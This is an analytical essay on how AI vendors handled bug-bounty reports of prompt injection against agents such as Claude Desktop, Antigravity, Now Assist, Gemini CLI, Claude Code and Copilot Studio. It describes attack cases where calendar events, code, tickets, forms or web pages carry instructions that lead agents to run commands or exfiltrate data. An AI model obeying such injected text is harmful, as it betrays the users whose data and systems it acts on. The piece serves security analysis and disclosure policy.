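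The report also carries a CVSS score of 10, the maximum. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that he had assigned the score himself. LayerX calls the attack "zero-click", although the user had to ask Claude to deal with the calendar. An assessor who counted that request as user interaction, as in the mail agent's vector, could give at most 9.6 under CVSS 3.1, or 8.8 if the harm stayed within one security authority.

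Narrower permission alone would have stopped this attack. Managing a calendar doesn't require running commands, so Claude could have done the task with the command extension switched off. But the user presumably installed that extension for some other job, so the permission would have to change with each task. A permanent sandbox would have protected files outside it, though the attacker's program could still have run inside.

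Seven months earlier, Anthropic had given the opposite answer to a report about the same platform. In *PromptJacking*, Koi Security examined three extensions that Anthropic itself had written to connect Claude to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. Koi Security reported that they had the same full system rights and more than 350,000 downloads combined.

Koi called the flaw unsanitised command injection. The extensions built system commands from text they received, without neutralising characters that the operating system would treat as further commands. If Claude read a malicious web page while answering an ordinary question, text from that page could run as a command on the user's machine. The attacker could then collect the user's browser passwords or cloud account keys.

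Koi reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty programme on 3 July 2025. The programme verified it as high severity, with a CVSS score of 8.9, and Anthropic fixed it in version 0.1.9. Koi confirmed the fix on 19 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*.

In this case, narrower permissions would have limited the harm without removing the bug. An extension that controls Chrome doesn't need to read cloud keys, and a sandbox could have blocked access to them. An injected command could still have used whatever access the extension needed for its own job, such as access to the user's messages for the iMessage extension. The code fix closed the route Koi had found but, judging by LayerX's description in February, left extensions with full system rights.

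Anthropic has also added a missing check to Claude Desktop. According to Oasis Security's *PromptFiction*, a link could deliver a prompt that Claude Desktop acted on without the user's consent. Since version 1.1.2321, a prompt from such a link waits in the input box until the user reads it and presses send. Removing permissions from Claude would have reduced what an attacker could do, but Claude would still have acted on a stranger's request.

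That suggests the refusal of LayerX's report does not reflect a general policy against adding checks. One difference between the cases is that the victim of the link had never asked Claude to do anything, whereas LayerX's user had typed a request and, according to Anthropic, had waived the prompts in advance.

### Antigravity with its safeguards off and on

Google's code editor Antigravity gives its agent access to files, a terminal and a browser. By default, the model decides whether a command is safe enough to run without asking the user. A week after the launch, Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, described five problems in the editor.

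In Rehberger's tests, instructions hidden in source code made the agent run a program from the internet or send private files to an outside server. The agent could also call any tool on a connected MCP server without approval. Rehberger described the flaw as a lack of human approval and too much reliance on the model to refuse. Google had licensed the agent's code from another editor, Windsurf, and he had reported several of the same problems to Windsurf in May 2025.

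Google responded with a public list of known issues and a statement that its team was working on fixes. According to the list, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on Hacker News, the agent is cautious with sensitive files but "there's no enforcement". Because the agent has permission to execute commands, untrusted content can influence it to run malicious ones.

Google does not pay bounties for known issues. *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (deadbits, 2025) describes reporting an injection that triggered tool calls. Google replied that this was expected behaviour or a known issue, and out of scope. Willison quotes another finder who was told that the behaviour was intended. Google rejected these individual reports but acknowledged the problem and promised to work on it, so they are only partly refusals.

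The list also discouraged people from reporting. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack in which a web page led the agent to steal credentials from a user's project. A default setting was supposed to keep the agent away from the file that held them, but the agent read it through the terminal. The agent then sent the credentials to a site that Google permitted by default, where anyone can collect incoming requests. PromptArmor did not report the attack because Google had already acknowledged the risk of data theft.

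In the PromptArmor case, a restriction therefore failed and the set of permitted sites was too broad, but Google never had to respond to a report about either problem. The published cases don't show how many other findings went unreported for the same reason.

*XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quotes a passage from the known-issues page in which Google invites a report if the automatic running of terminal commands is switched off. Google therefore treats running a malicious command as a known issue only if the user lets the agent run commands freely, which is where the hypothesis would draw the line.

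Google fixed a flaw that Pillar Security found in Antigravity's Secure Mode, which is meant for users who want tighter limits on the agent. Pillar found that one kind of tool call never reached the software that enforced those limits, so an attacker could still run code with Secure Mode on. Pillar reported this to Google on 6 January 2026. Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop.

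The product, the route of attack and the harm were much the same in both cases. The main difference was that in Pillar's case the user had switched on a protection that Google's software failed to apply.

Narrower permissions are an awkward fix for Antigravity because a coding agent needs a terminal to test what it writes. Willison makes this point on Hacker News and adds that code the agent writes can do anything the agent could. He advises limiting the credentials instead, by giving the agent only keys for test accounts with strict spending limits. An attacker could still steal these keys, but they would be less useful. In PromptArmor's attack, blocking the agent's whole process from accessing the credentials file would have prevented the theft, provided the coding task didn't need those credentials.

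### Now Assist and its default teams

ServiceNow's Now Assist provides agents that handle support tickets and other company records. These agents can find one another and hand over work, and each normally runs with the rights of the person who started the interaction. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described how an attacker could exploit this.

In AppOmni's test, the attacker was an employee who could create tickets but not read other people's. The attacker wrote instructions into a ticket, and an administrator later asked an agent to categorise it. That agent could only read and summarise tickets, so it called on a second agent that could also create and update records. Together they copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to make an attacker an administrator and to email records outside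 the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

AppOmni identified ServiceNow's default configuration as the flaw. Agents deployed to the same chat channel automatically join one team, and they can discover one another unless someone changes the setting. Aaron Costello, who found the problem, said in The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain defaults.

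According to AppOmni, ServiceNow agreed that the behaviour was intended and changed its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. TechRadar reported in *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* that ServiceNow would not change the product. This account comes from AppOmni, which found the behaviour, and from press reports rather than a statement published by ServiceNow. AppOmni's article also promotes its own tool for monitoring such agents.

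Updating the documentation could still affect a later report, because it brings the default closer to meeting the CVE rules' exception for well-documented, widely known defaults.

Narrower permissions would have stopped the theft that AppOmni demonstrated. An agent that categorises tickets doesn't need help from one that can rewrite records. If the administrator had put the two agents in separate teams, the first could still have read the confidential ticket but couldn't have copied it anywhere. Running the agents with the user's rights didn't help, because the user was an administrator. As with the mail agent, the attacker exploited rights that the user legitimately held.

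AppOmni also recommends requiring approval for any tool that changes records or sends email. Approval would protect organisations that need the two agents to work together, but only if the administrator noticed that a request to categorise one ticket had turned into a request to copy another.

### When the operator's restrictions failed

Many software projects run coding agents automatically on GitHub, where anyone can submit a bug report or a proposed change. The agent reads these submissions unsupervised, so the project relies on restrictions set in advance. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in this setting.

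Google's agent, Gemini CLI, could run shell commands, but an operator could limit it to a list of harmless ones. Google recommended a strict list for projects that used the agent to sort issues submitted by the public. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Meged tested the configuration Google's documentation recommended for untrusted input and found that the software didn't enforce a restriction the operator had set.

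According to Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Gemini CLI ignored the details of the operator's list of allowed commands in a mode that runs tools without asking. An operator who allowed only "echo", a command that prints text, had in effect allowed every command. Separately, Gemini CLI trusted the settings in any project folder when it ran without a user present, so a stranger could supply settings through a proposed change.

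Google fixed both faults in version 0.39.1 and credited Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. The agent now applies the list in that mode, and it loads a folder's settings only after an operator declares the folder trusted. Google warned that the changes would break some existing workflows. Unlike LayerX's CVSS score, the score of 10 here appears in a published advisory for a flaw the vendor accepted. The flaw was later assigned CVE-2026-12537, according to Corgea's *Gemini CLI*.

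The operator in the Gemini CLI attack had already limited the agent to a list of harmless commands. Applying that list would have kept an attacker from running arbitrary commands, but the software failed to do so. The agent therefore had more permission in practice than the operator's settings showed.

Meged's findings on Anthropic's agent, Claude Code Action, are harder to classify. The agent could read a proposed change, run commands that its software classified as safe, and post the results on a public page. In Meged's attacks, the software approved a command because it only read information, then published the output by default. Meged told Help Net Security that neither step was wrong alone, but together they exposed secrets from Anthropic's own project. He said the flaw was in how the software made those decisions and passed them on, and that prompt injection was only the delivery mechanism.

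Anthropic patched the findings and paid bounties over several rounds. Meged says the fixes were careful and each closed the hole it targeted, but he also learned from each one where to look next. In the last round he recovered secrets through a channel that none of the earlier fixes had closed. He thinks paying for one bypass at a time can make it seem that a vendor has solved a problem when the underlying exposure remains.

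Narrower permissions would have helped only in part. If the agent had been unable to read the secrets, it couldn't have published them, but it needs at least one credential to post comments. Without permission to post, it couldn't have leaked the secrets on the public page, but posting was a main reason for running it.

One of the Claude Code flaws was a permission that was plainly too broad. The web tool treated all of huggingface.co, a site where anyone can publish AI models, as approved in advance. *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, explains that requests to any page there skipped both the confirmation prompt and the operator's tool restrictions. An attacker with pages on the site could use the agent's requests to send out private data.

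Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163, and Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) attributes the report to Novee. Wiz gives it a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.1, while the CVE record reproduced in Arawa's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) has a CVSS 4.0 score of 6. Narrower permission would have closed the channel. The default gave the agent more permission than it needed, and the flaw still got its own CVE number. But the same default overrode a restriction that an operator might have set, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would have accepted a report that only said the permission was too broad.

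eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports that the researcher RyotaK found an error in the code that checks whether a contributor has permission to trigger Claude Code. Strangers could get past the check and have their text treated as trusted input. Anthropic fixed the error in a later version.

Meged also found a weakness in the sandbox of OpenAI's Codex, where one stage of a workflow could leave behind data that the next stage trusted. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, says the three products share a fault in which the product marks something as safe at one stage and a later component uses it with more authority. Published accounts don't give OpenAI's response, so Codex isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis.

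### Copilot Studio

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets organisations build their own agents and connect them to company data. Capsule Security found that an agent processing a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and data, would follow instructions an attacker had typed into the form. The agent could then send private data to a server the attacker controlled, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026).

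Capsule called the flaw prompt injection, meaning that the agent treated a stranger's form entry as instructions. In CSO Online's report, Capsule doesn't mention any restriction that Microsoft had promised but failed to enforce. The agent used access that its builder had given it. The hypothesis therefore predicts that Microsoft would refuse the report.

Microsoft accepted Capsule's report. Capsule submitted it on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times, a small news site. A week later Microsoft published CVE-2026-21520. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), which copies the advisory's main fields, lists the severity as "Critical". The CVSS score is 7.5, based on the same values that the mail agent's theft would have if the agent summarised new mail automatically.

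Microsoft labels the flaw as CWE-77, command injection, in the CVE record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). That label normally describes software that builds a command from outside text without neutralising special characters, which is what Koi found in the Claude extensions. A model that follows instructions in a form entry does something similar, but the programmer has no fixed set of special characters to neutralise. The record lists an official fix without describing it, and doesn't mention the agent's permissions or any change to them.

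Claw Times reports that, according to Capsule, the patch did not fully stop data from leaking. That claim needs better confirmation. It would be consistent with a repair that targeted the injected text but left the agent's access unchanged. Researchers saw signs of such a repair after an earlier report on Copilot Studio. Writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, they say that Microsoft rated the flaw they exploited as critical and fixed it within two months. Their tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a filter that recognised the malicious text.

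Narrower permissions might have stopped the theft, depending on what the agent was for. If it only had to file form entries, its builder could have denied it any way to send data outside the organisation. But if it also had to email the people who filled in the forms, it would have needed a way to send data out, as the answering agent did. The choice was largely up to the customer who built the agent, but Microsoft didn't use that as a reason to refuse the report.

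Microsoft also assigned CVE-2026-24299 to a chain of data thefts that Rehberger had reported in its Copilot assistants, and it patched the flaws involved, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*.

Capsule reported a similar attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, with the instructions sent through a public sales form. Salesforce told VentureBeat that it had "remediated the specific scenario described", Claw Times reports, and it made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions. Like Anthropic's repair of the link in Claude Desktop, this change added a check but did not remove any permissions.

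### Does the hypothesis hold?

A fair test of the hypothesis has to classify each case by the finder's description rather than the vendor's label. Otherwise the test is circular, because a vendor that accepts a report can make it fit the hypothesis by calling the problem a coding error, as Microsoft did.

| Case | Did a restriction fail, or was there a coding error? | Predicted answer | Actual answer |
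|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop, calendar event that ran code | No | Refusal | Refusal |
| Now Assist, agents recruiting each other | No | Refusal | Refusal, with clearer documentation |
| Antigravity, default settings | No, in the reports Google answered | Refusal | Reports rejected as known issues, with fixes promised |
| Antigravity, Secure Mode | Yes | Fix | Fix |
| Three official Claude extensions | Yes | Fix | Fix |
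| Gemini CLI, ignored command list | Yes | Fix | Fix |
| Claude Code, site approved in advance | Yes, the operator's restrictions didn't apply | Fix | Fix |
| Claude Code Action, published secrets | Unclear, since each step worked as designed | Unclear | Fix, over several rounds |
| Claude Desktop, prompt in a link | Unclear, since a check was missing | Unclear | Fix |
| Copilot Studio, instructions in a form | No | Refusal | Fix |

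The evidence supports half of the hypothesis. Vendors fixed all four of the clear failures in the table, and the two answers on Antigravity are good evidence that the failed restriction made the difference. PromptArmor's finding might have been an exception, but Google never received it as a report.

Vendors don't always refuse reports that an agent used rights somebody had given it. Anthropic and ServiceNow refused such reports, but Microsoft accepted one and Salesforce responded to another by changing a default. A reporter can expect a vendor to repair a restriction that doesn't work, but can't assume the vendor will refuse a report because no restriction existed.

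Who runs the software may explain some of the difference. Microsoft hosts Copilot Studio and could change it for every customer at once, whereas Claude Desktop's extensions run on users' own machines with tools the users picked. But ServiceNow refused a report even though it also sells a hosted service.

How much a fix would disrupt the product is a more promising explanation. Microsoft could block a kind of malicious text without removing any function from its customers. To satisfy LayerX, Anthropic would have had to restrict how Claude combines tools, and ServiceNow would have had to change the way agents find each other, which it sells as a feature. LayerX expects resistance when a fix means limiting the model's autonomy or redesigning the boundaries between connectors. Disruption can't fully explain the decisions, though, because Google accepted changes to Gemini CLI that it knew would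 break some customers' workflows.

Vendors don't seem to decide which reports to fix based on how much a narrower permission would help. In both outright refusals, a narrower permission would have prevented the demonstrated harm, since neither managing a calendar nor categorising a ticket needed the power the attacker used. In the official Claude extensions, Anthropic corrected the code but left the broader permissions in place. Of the fixes whose details are public, only the one for Claude Code's pre-approved site clearly narrowed a default permission.

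The public records don't classify these flaws as excess permission either. The records for Copilot Studio, Gemini CLI and the Claude Code site list six different CWE labels between them, including command injection and an over-permissive list of allowed inputs. None of the three includes CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, so a search for that label would miss even the default that Anthropic narrowed.

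## Are the vendors' reasons for refusing sound?

Vendors have refused reports because the user had granted the permission, because the agent behaved as intended, or because the problem lay in a setting. Each reason is sound for some agents but not others. The vendors' reward rules are useful evidence because companies write them before any particular dispute.

However, a reward rule governs only payment, and a company can fix a flaw it won't pay for. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, a researcher whose report earns nothing may still receive public credit if the report leads to a fix.

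### The user granted the permission

Anthropic put this reason plainly in its August 2026 documentation for its coding agent: ["Claude Code only has the permissions you grant it."]

People own their computers and accounts, and some want an agent that works without interruption. If they install a tool that runs commands and switch off the approval prompts, the vendor can protect them only by overriding their choice. Anthropic applies this reasoning to a mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking, in its bounty rules of May 2026. Other software on the machine may then run an edited file, but Anthropic holds the user who enabled the mode responsible and doesn't count the result as a vulnerability.

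The reply is that a user can consent to a tool without consenting to a stranger's use of it. An employer who gives an assistant a company card hasn't agreed to purchases that a stranger requests by letter. The user in LayerX's example let Claude run commands and asked it to take care of some calendar events, but never agreed to let an event's author choose the commands. Anthropic's advice to be careful when installing MCP servers wouldn't have helped, because neither the calendar connector nor the command extension was malicious.

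Google's reward rules for AI products support this reply. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's examples of qualifying flaws include an injected prompt that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker, which is almost exactly the mail agent's theft. An assistant could do this only if it already had access to the mail, so Google evidently doesn't treat that access as consent to the theft. OODA Loop also mentions an earlier flaw in which a poisoned calendar event could open smart shutters. This resembles LayerX's attack, except that Google makes both the calendar and the assistant, while the user in LayerX's attack had added the command tool.

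Default settings weaken the vendor's argument further. Claude Code starts in auto mode by default in the terminal and VS Code, so someone who never opened the settings is using a mode that Anthropic chose for them.

A vendor can fairly rely on the user's permission if the user chose a broad setting over a usable narrower one and knew what an outsider might do with it. Even then, the user's choice doesn't determine who should fix the flaw. Paz, the LayerX researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that the industry needs a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures each layer of an AI tool. In his example, the user could have kept the prompts on, but only Anthropic could change how Claude combines a calendar with a command tool.

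### The agent crossed no security boundary

A security boundary separates parties with different rights. The mail agent used a valid token for its user's own account, so it did nothing the user couldn't have done. Comparing rights is a practical test because the vendor doesn't have to guess what the user wanted.

OpenAI (2026) similarly divides reports between two reward programmes. Its security programme covers flaws that give users access "beyond authorized permissions". A newer safety programme covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks an agent, and it accepts problems even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. OpenAI may move reports between the two, so it could still treat a hijacked agent as a vulnerability.

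The test gives a different result if the vendor compares the user with the attacker. The attacker had no right to read the victim's mail but got a copy of it. Microsoft makes this comparison in its severity classification for AI systems. It rates prompt injection as "critical" if an attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything, and as "important" if the user has to act. The mail theft would probably be rated important, because the user asks for a summary, but critical if the agent summarised new mail automatically.

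Google also considers the effect on the victim. The top category in its AI programme covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that such an attack on a flagship product can earn $20,000 and the theft of sensitive data $15,000. The same article lists prompt injection as out of scope, but the explanation it gives from Google is about content, such as getting a model to produce a forbidden answer. Under its October 2023 rules, Google already accepted injections that invisibly changed a victim's account.

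Cross-site request forgery is the older precedent. Website operators treat it as a flaw even though the browser sends a valid cookie. Microsoft pays the same amounts for request forgery in its Copilot bounty programme as for "inference manipulation", its category for prompt injection and similar attacks. A vendor that accepts request forgery as a flaw can't consistently reject a report of agent hijacking only because the credentials were valid.

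The vendor is right to refuse if the attack harms only the person who typed it, and Microsoft excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone else. The vendor is also right about accidents such as Replit's, which may be serious but involve no second party. This reason is the weakest of the vendors' reasons when an outsider commits a theft.

Defeating it doesn't establish that the permission was the flaw, though. Microsoft's AI classification has no category for a permission the agent didn't need. In its separate classification for Windows, Microsoft rates a vulnerability higher if an attacker can combine it with by-design behaviour to achieve something worse. Under that approach, the prompt injection would be more serious because the mail agent could send mail, but the ability to send wouldn't be treated as a flaw.

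### Broad access is the product's purpose

An assistant that can't act is much less useful. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) mentions that Microsoft 365 Copilot can draft and send email, create documents and update calendar entries, which customers want it to do. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* describes security and usefulness as in direct competition. Paz partly agrees, calling it a "catch-22" that people must give these tools deep access to sensitive data to get the benefits.

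Google's *What is an abuse risk?*, an older guide for people reporting problems, gives the most careful version of the argument. Google distinguishes a vulnerability, a loophole that needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a feature worth keeping. In its example, a social network lets people import their contacts to see which friends use the app. A spammer could use the same feature to build a large database of users. Permission to send mail is similar, because it is useful to the account's owner but dangerous under someone else's control.

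Google recommends that the social network set a quota on how many contacts a person can look up in a given time. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a report could qualify for a reward if it revealed a design or implementation problem that might cause significant harm, so a report about a feature that worked as intended could still earn one.

The distinction now matters less for Google's AI products. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced that Google was moving AI abuse issues into a new programme that also covers AI security issues. One of its three principles for Google's own agents is that their powers "must be carefully limited".

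A vendor can often limit those powers without removing the function. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials on its servers and gives the agent's virtual machine a short-lived credential for that session. A proxy adds the GitHub credentials to requests and blocks branch deletions. The agent can still submit code, but someone who took over the machine would not find the GitHub credentials there.

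Microsoft has also conceded that intended behaviour can be unsafe. *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* explains that a system can be "working as designed" while taking steps a person would be unlikely to approve, and gives overly broad permissions as one possible cause. The post promotes Microsoft's own controls for agents, but the admission is still relevant when a vendor answers a report by saying the behaviour is intended.

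The product's purpose justifies only the powers that its advertised job requires. A coding agent needs a terminal, but it usually doesn't need credentials for a live database. Even a required power may need a check. Some users may keep a to-do list in their calendar and want Claude to act on it by running commands, so Claude needs both tools. A rule that always kept calendar text away from the command tool would prevent this. Asking for consent once, the minimum that LayerX proposes, would allow it but might also let a later calendar event from a stranger trigger a command. Requiring approval for each command would be safer, but it would add to the interruptions that users already dislike.

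### There is nothing to patch

Vendors run reward programmes largely to improve their products, so they want reports that lead to product changes. Google (2020) offered rewards for abuse risks that would result in changes to product code, rather than the removal of individual pieces of abusive content. For AI safety flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI looks for a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". If an integrator gave an agent an administrator's token when a read-only one was available, the vendor can't release an update that narrows the token's permissions.

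Microsoft says that vulnerabilities based on user configuration typically don't earn a Copilot bounty. It went further in its February and March 2026 programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which excluded flaws in any "user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation".

This reasoning doesn't extend to defaults, because the vendor chooses them and can change them in the next version. The Copilot programme also pays up to $8,000 for "web security misconfiguration", so Microsoft doesn't regard every faulty setting as someone else's responsibility. Whether a refusal is sound depends on who chose the setting and whether the product offered a narrower one. If it didn't, the vendor can add one.

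The test can also become circular, because a vendor's choice of repair can help determine what a report is worth. The 2026 Microsoft 365 Copilot programme excluded vulnerabilities that Microsoft addressed by changing only the documentation. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk. ServiceNow answered AppOmni's report by clarifying its documentation, but that doesn't show that its defaults needed no change.

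Vendors sometimes also argue that the fault lies in another company's component. Microsoft (2025) has moved away from that position. It now includes all its online services in its bounty programme by default and aims to reward research "wherever our customers may be impacted". Its Copilot programme covers third-party and open-source components included in the service. A mail assistant's vendor could likewise take responsibility for the general-purpose connector it chose, even if another company wrote it.

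A vendor can reasonably close a report as a configuration problem if the integrator rejected a safe, documented setting that would have worked. The vendor should still warn the integrator, which may not know that the setting it chose is dangerous.

### Nobody can define what a general assistant needs

A general assistant gets its permissions before it gets its tasks, so limiting them further means guessing which ones it will need. If the guess were too narrow, the assistant would fail at a task the user reasonably expected it to do. The vendors didn't rely on this argument in their published refusals, but it would strengthen several of the reasons they gave.

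According to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), AI vulnerabilities in general are harder to classify and fix because they fall outside traditional threat models and often exploit systems that behave probabilistically. A vendor may therefore have no established standard for how much access a general assistant should have.

Microsoft advises customers to turn off connections that allow every tool and enable only the tools each agent needs, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path*. Following this advice requires working out what an agent needs, which is feasible for an agent that processes invoices but much harder for a personal assistant, whose user may want help with invoices today and travel tomorrow.

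A general assistant can start with few permissions without a complete list of its future tasks. In manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code starts with read-only permissions and asks before it edits files or runs most commands. Whether the agent needs another permission becomes clearer when a task calls for it. The drawback is more prompts, which people may approve without reading.

Vendors can therefore reasonably reply that a general assistant's needs are unclear when someone claims to know the one correct set of permissions for it. That reply is weak when someone has found a permission that none of the advertised functions uses. It doesn't address a report of a missing recipient check, which can be a flaw even if the assistant needs to send mail.

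### What each side stands to gain

A vendor that redesigns permissions may have to change its connectors, ask existing users for consent again and break automations that nobody has attacked. These burdens can make it reasonable to ask for evidence of harm before changing the product for everyone, though they don't make a refusal correct.

Vendors also have to read every report. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes a surge in submissions as AI tools made code easier to analyse. Many reports were poor or described flaws that nobody could realistically exploit, so Google put more weight on real-world impact. SecurityWeek reports complaints that some Chrome rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous size, although Google expected its total payments in 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

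Excess permissions would be especially easy to report in bulk. Someone could use an AI tool to compare hundreds of agents' permissions with their product pages and file a complaint about every mismatch. Anthropic guards against such reports by requiring a working demonstration and closing theoretical reports from scanners or AI. This filter is sensible as long as it doesn't also exclude a demonstrated theft that depends on a broad permission.

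Public CVE counts may discourage vendors from accepting reports. A vendor that assigns a CVE to each broad default permission will appear, to customers who compare only totals, to have more flaws than a competitor that refuses the same reports or fixes the defaults quietly. None of the published refusals mentions CVE counts, so this motive is only a possibility.

Researchers have interests too. Microsoft offers these maximum awards for complete reports about Copilot:

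| Type of vulnerability | Critical | Important | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Cross-site request forgery | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Web security misconfiguration | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

A researcher who found the mail theft would therefore earn more if Microsoft classified it as improper access control than as inference manipulation, and nothing if Microsoft rated the severity low. Security companies also gain publicity from severe findings, and LayerX assigned its own CVSS score. These interests are a good reason to check the severity and the label independently, but they don't make the demonstration false.

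### Paying for one bypass at a time

Reward programmes also influence which part of a problem a vendor repairs. Meged of Novee told Help Net Security that a bounty covers one specific bug, so a vendor can pay generously for several rounds and still treat each bypass as an isolated finding. He thinks this can leave a shared design fault open. He thinks Anthropic was right to pay and doesn't accuse it of bad faith, but he prefers Google's description of its Gemini CLI repair as an "Update to the Trust Model" because it acknowledges a problem with the design.

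Meged proposes checking trust again whenever a later component uses an earlier result. For example, software that approved a command because it only reads files should check again before publishing what the command read. This supports reporting the missing check more than reporting the permission. He says most teams already audit what an agent can do, and that the exposure he keeps finding comes afterwards, when one component passes its results to another.

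The criticism also applies to a vendor that blocks one malicious email at a time and leaves its summarising agent able to send mail. OpenAI requires that a reported hijacking work at least 50% of the time, which helps exclude flukes but can have a similar effect. Suppose a model update reduces an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%. The attack no longer qualifies under that rule, but if each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends ten emails still has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once:

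1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.994

Removing the permission to send would defeat all ten attempts to steal mail by email.

Anthropic's rules partly address the criticism. Anthropic pays one bounty for vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. In May 2026 it announced work on a "more holistic fix" for ways around Claude Code's permission prompt for commands, and it expects to close many new reports of these as duplicates until that work is finished. Similarly, under the rules of Microsoft's Copilot programme, vulnerability patterns typically earn nothing if the company is investigating broad mitigations for them.

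Grouping reports this way directs attention to the shared cause, but it gives researchers less reason to submit variants that the planned fix might miss. For a similar reason, PromptArmor didn't report its Antigravity attack. A vendor could reduce this problem by publishing what the fix is meant to cover and paying for attacks that still work after its release.

### Reports that are hardest to refuse

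A vendor has the weakest grounds for refusing a report when its software failed to enforce a restriction it had promised. The vendor can't say the user granted the permission, because the user withheld it. By promising the restriction, the vendor also agreed that the agent should be unable to take the restricted action, and it can fix the code that failed to block that action.

The exact wording of the vendor's promise affects whether a refusal is sound. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools write outside the folder where it started. Anthropic warns that this boundary is only a permission prompt, so a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. A report that an approved command did so would describe documented behaviour. If the user had turned on the sandbox, which restricts commands at the operating-system level, and a command wrote to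 a folder the sandbox should have blocked, the report would describe a failed restriction.

The other promising kind of report shows that a product's default permissions are broader than its documented function needs. For the summarising agent, the reporter would compare the default token's permissions with the product page and demonstrate the theft on a test account. The vendor could not then blame an integrator's setting or argue that customers bought the product to send mail. It might still file the report as prompt injection, so the reporter should also show that a read-only token is enough for summarising. There is less evidence that this kind of report succeeds, because the clearest published case of a vendor narrowing a default, Claude Code's pre-approved website, also involved restrictions that failed.

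An answering agent fits neither description if its documentation says it sends mail and its vendor never promised to check recipients. Someone reporting an attack on such an agent would do better to lead with the stolen mail than with the agent's permission to send mail, because Microsoft and Google both judge these attacks by their effect on the victim.
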